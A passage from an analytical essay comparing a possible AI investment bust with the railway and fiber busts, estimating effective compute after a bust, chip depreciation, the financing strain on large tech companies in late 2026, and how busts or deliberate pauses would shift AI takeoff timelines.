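| Growth in revenue | 12% over the previous year | More than threefold a year at the two largest developers |

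The last row shows the important difference. Railway revenue was still growing in 1847, but to reach the hoped-for £60 million by 1852 it would have had to grow about 48% a year, four times that year's rate. If AI revenue keeps growing at its recent pace, it could match the present level of investment within two years. But the comparison is too favorable to AI in another way, because a railway line could still be useful if traffic took decades to arrive, while chips lose their value within years.

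Economists also disagree about whether AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, published in early 2025, notes that American households took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption of both electric lighting and personal computers. Steam engines added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, then 0.38% a year for another 20. Most economists who study AI reason from this kind of history and don't consider that AI might improve itself. Many people at AI companies think self-improvement makes the history irrelevant.

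The magazine takes a position in between. It expects AI to automate AI research eventually, but argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit the gains at first. If AI's research ideas are no better than people's, a company would do better to use its chips to test the ideas it already has. The magazine forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points a year to economic growth in the near future, probably toward the lower end. Added to current world growth of about 3%, that would double output every 6 to 12 years. This would be extraordinary compared with the growth that railways or electricity brought, but too slow for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

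These cases weaken the simple argument that heavy spending on AI implies a slow takeoff. Investors spent heavily on railways and fiber because they expected those technologies to be valuable. Large AI budgets alone are evidence of the same expectation, but they are little evidence of whether the benefits will arrive gradually or all at once.

The slow spread of railways and electric motors doesn't show that AI must also spread slowly. A railway couldn't plan the next line, but AI systems already do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. The delays that held back factory owners and Internet users may therefore not apply inside an AI company, even if they still apply to most of its customers.

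## What an AI investment bust would leave behind

The railway and fiber crashes ruined many investors but left track and cable that people went on using. An AI bust would similarly leave chips and data centers, and research would probably continue on a smaller scale. If investors later returned, each dollar would buy far more than before, so a bust could rebuild some of the spending overhang that the boom had used up. This would happen in steps:

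1. Lenders and shareholders stop financing companies that spend more than they earn.
2. Those companies order fewer chips and postpone new data centers.
3. Installed chips become cheap to rent, because their owners would rather earn a little from them than leave them idle.
4. Researchers carry on with smaller budgets, and chips and algorithms keep improving.
5. Investors return, and their money buys better chips to run better algorithms.

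A fall in share prices starts a bust only if it leads companies to cut their spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, 2026, their largest one-day fall ever, according to 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The company did not change its spending plan for the year. Meta's shares also fell, after results that looked strong at first glance, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. Yet Meta raised the bottom of its planned spending range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to outside suppliers delivering data center capacity late.

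Share prices matter more to companies that need to sell shares or borrow. Even these companies can take a long time to cut orders. British railway investment more than tripled in the two years after share prices peaked. AI companies have also signed long-term contracts, so chip deliveries could keep rising for a year or more after a crash.

### What a returning dollar would buy

Suppose investors stop paying for AI computing and return after three years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives an older estimate of how quickly chips improve. At that rate, a dollar buys 1.3³, or 2.2, times as much computation when investors return. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they become 27 times as efficient, so the dollar buys about 59 times as much effective compute. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, it buys about 7 times as much.

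Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar improves 49% a year, with a 90% range from 36% to 66%. The table compares the two estimates.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips improve 1.3-fold a year | Chips improve 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 59 times | 89 times |
| 1.6-fold | 9 times | 14 times |
| 1.5-fold | 7 times | 11 times |

A slump could speed up or slow down chip improvement. Chip designers would have less money for new designs, but they could cut their prices. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high profit margin. That margin gives Nvidia room to lower prices if demand falls.

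Most of the 59-fold or 89-fold gain would have happened without a bust. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on its largest training run, cuts this to $250 million for two years, and then returns to $1 billion. The next table shows this case, using the newer chip estimate and setting effective compute before the bust at 1.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
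| Bust, algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 1 | 1.1 | 5 | 89 | 18-fold |
| Bust, algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 11 | 9-fold |
| No bust, spending grows 3.5-fold a year | 1 | 16 | 245 | 3,800 | 16-fold |

When the money returns, effective compute rises about as much as it does in one ordinary year of the boom, and the developer is still far behind where it would have been. A much larger jump would require spending well above the old level. To catch up with the no-bust row in year 3, the developer would need to spend about $43 billion, 172 times as much as the year before. Chipmakers that had gone two years without large orders probably couldn't supply that many chips.

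### Research with fewer experiments

Algorithms may improve more slowly during a bust because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard economic model of research, which for algorithms says:

**Yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computation used for experiments. The constant β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the simplest case, both equal 1, and the gain in a year is proportional to E.

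Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year because the compute used for experiments has been tripling too. If that compute stops growing, efficiency rises only 4.3-fold over the next three years, instead of 27-fold. If it falls to a quarter of its old level, efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, a dollar invested after those three years would buy about 14 times as much effective compute as before the bust in the first case and 6 times as much in the second.

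Cheap chips would soften this slowdown. If a research budget falls by three-quarters but chip rents halve, researchers can still run half as many experiments as before. They could also keep working on things that need less computing power. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho observed that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

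The gain from an algorithm can also depend on the scale of training, as it does with the Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an estimate that training algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, measured on the increasingly large training runs of those years. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain was only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Most of that came from the switch to the Transformer, so a period without a similar invention would see much less. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with the amount of data and the size of the model held fixed. For a long bust, these figures make the lower rows of the first table more plausible than the threefold row.

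But an idea can also become more valuable as computation grows. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that triples efficiency today but would improve it 100-fold with much more computation. Researchers might find such an algorithm during a bust but not get its full benefit until large training runs resumed. It would add most to the recovery if those runs were much larger than the ones before the bust. Researchers might also miss the algorithm altogether, because an idea that helps only a little in a small experiment is easy to overlook.

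### How long chips and buildings stay useful

Chips lose their value much faster than railways or fiber. If computation per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, new chips will deliver 3.3 times as much per dollar after three years. A buyer who can get new chips should then pay at most about 30% of the original price for a three-year-old one, and less if it also uses more electricity. An owner who has already paid for the chip will keep running it as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

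Chipmakers will have sold roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if sales grow as expected. If an extreme bust then stopped all sales for three years, the share of this fleet still in use would depend on how long chips remain worth running.

| Useful life of a chip | Share of the fleet still useful at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | None |
| 4 years | About 60% |
| 5 years | About 86% |
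| 6 years | About 97% |

The share changes so much because most of the chips are very new. Alphabet assumes a six-year life for most servers in its accounts, which would leave nearly the whole fleet available. In a more realistic bust, companies would still buy some chips. But if investors stayed away for six or seven years, most of the fleet would be obsolete when they returned.

Buildings and power connections last longer than chips and take years to replace, while a developer can buy chips in about six months. An investor who took over a finished site with power could have new chips running years earlier than one who started from nothing, although newer chips might need different cooling. Buildings made up 39% of the recent growth in Microsoft's physical assets, so a large part of the boom's spending could still be useful after the chips wore out.

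Chip factories would survive too, and their idle production lines could quickly supply a recovery. But manufacturers would probably cancel their expansions and, like the gas turbine makers, be slow to expand again.

### Who would own the remains

A bust would help a small team catch up only if the team could get these assets and larger companies couldn't. In a discussion of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, one commenter argues that survivors such as Google would have their pick of the failed companies' researchers and nearly finished data centers. The five largest American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so even if every other owner failed, less than a third would come up for sale.

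A small team could still rent chips. At $2 an hour, $100 million rents about 5,700 H100s for a year, and if rents fell to 50 cents, it would rent about 23,000. But a company with $10 billion would also get four times as many chips, so it would still have 100 times as many as the small team. That ratio would shrink only if large companies cut their budgets by a larger percentage than small teams did.

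They might have little reason to give up. The same commenter estimates that annual revenue of $40 to $80 billion would let one company run two to four gigawatts of computing for training by 2030, and the same amount for serving customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already above that range in October 2026, though it has committed to spending far more. The commenter thinks a bust might leave training compute in 2031 at about a third of the level in an optimistic forecast. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about eight months.

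A small team would have a better chance if human-level AI needed a new algorithm and very few chips, as Byrnes believes. The team could then afford the chips without a bust, though it might still benefit from hiring researchers who had lost their jobs or stopped believing in language models.

### Signs of fragility in late 2026

By the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest spenders were using more cash than their businesses generated.

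| | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | No comparable cloud business |
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion | 48% |

These figures come from 王, who points out that some of them reflect temporary causes. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and was stockpiling its own AI chips to sell. Supplier delays kept Microsoft's spending about $5 billion below plan, which made its cash flow look better.

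The shortfalls will probably continue. S&P Global Ratings expects these four companies, together with Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. They will need to borrow, sell shares or use savings for at least another year. Amazon has said its capital spending will rise significantly in 2027.

The largest companies can still borrow for very long periods. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has sold bonds that run until 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year note. Long loans make a sudden crisis less likely, because lenders can't demand their money back next year. But the debt will far outlast the equipment. If chips last six years, Meta will have to replace them about six times before the last of its bonds falls due.

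Strong demand is the main evidence against an early bust. Microsoft's business customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, 73% more than a year earlier. Token use on Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running AI models, has grown nearly 17-fold in a year. Older chips were also still in demand in November, though rents on some newer ones fell sharply afterwards.

Contracts to rent chips are secure only if the customers can pay. Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI, which is still losing money and struggling to raise more. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would have spare chips and less reason to order more. So a financing problem at one large developer could lead companies that are still profitable to order fewer chips.

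Smaller cloud companies and data center developers look more vulnerable than the largest companies because they rely more on lenders. If they failed while demand stayed strong, the third step of the bust might not happen, because other customers would quickly take their chips and rental prices would stay high. Ownership would become more concentrated, but the amount of computing power in use would change little.

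### Busts and deliberate delays

AI companies can also slow down on purpose. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company will use the time mainly to improve security and alignment, and that the delay is "very substantial" for such a close race.

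The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the six-week delay matters much less for takeoff. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research, which is most of the work that produces better models, continues during the six weeks.

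Lifland also estimates the effect of making companies wait before they use each new model for research. The last row of the table is an estimate by Larsen and Dean, from the same group.

| Deliberate delay | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
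| 60–90 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |
| A 15% cap on the share of compute for research into more capable AI | The intelligence explosion arrives about a year later |

The waiting periods have a larger effect on later milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

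A bust would affect more of the research process than any of the first three delays, because most companies would get fewer new chips, run fewer experiments and perhaps employ fewer researchers. The closest comparison is the cap, which would cut the computing power for such research by about three-quarters. An industry-wide cut of that size might cause a delay at least as long, especially if deliveries of new chips also stopped.

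Slower growth in computing power alone can cause a long delay if algorithmic progress depends on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, to project when AI will complete month-long tasks half the time. It projects 2033, compared with 2029 if computing power kept growing at its old rate. AI has since progressed faster than the trend behind those dates, and the model excludes a software intelligence explosion. If AI researchers can make rapid progress on existing chips, the delay would be much shorter.

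A bust also differs from a deliberate delay in what it leaves behind. A company that postpones a training run can use the time for safety research and keep buying chips, so it has more of them when training resumes. During a bust, the number of chips grows slowly or shrinks, and safety research may lose funding too. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that many funders will leave the field and that the public will dismiss warnings about human-level AI as sales talk.

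### When a bust would make takeoff faster

If investors return gradually, a bust mostly postpones a slow takeoff. Companies would install better chips over several years, each new model would replace a slightly weaker one, and customers would have time to find uses for it. A slow takeoff is also likely if companies fail because of competition. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that generative AI could transform the economy while its makers lose money, because open models a few months behind the leaders limit what they can charge. AI would still be spreading through the economy in that case, and cheaper computing might help.

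A faster takeoff is more likely if a breakthrough comes while many chips are idle. Final training runs normally use about a twentieth of a large developer's computing power. Suppose a bust cuts this to an eightieth, and the developer then responds to a new result by using a quarter of its chips for one run. That run gets 20 times as many chips without the developer buying any. If algorithms also improve threefold over a year, effective compute rises 60-fold, which is about 18 months of growth at the boom's pace.

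The jump could be larger if language models had stopped improving and the breakthrough was a different kind of algorithm. Investors would have had good reason to pull out, and weaker versions of the new system wouldn't already be doing useful work on the chips. The idle chips could then run many copies of the new system as soon as it worked. Shulman and Sandberg described a similar situation in 2010, in which cheap hardware is already available when the right software is developed.

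A bust could also free up chips for AI research. Moving chips from customers to research normally costs a large developer billions of dollars in lost sales, but if the customers had already left, the move would cost little more than electricity. A company with AI good enough to do AI research might begin a software intelligence explosion during a bust, provided it could still pay its bills.

If AI can replace a leading company's researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a bust would have to begin very soon to have much effect before then. Even if it did, the chips that companies have already ordered would keep arriving for much of the time in between.
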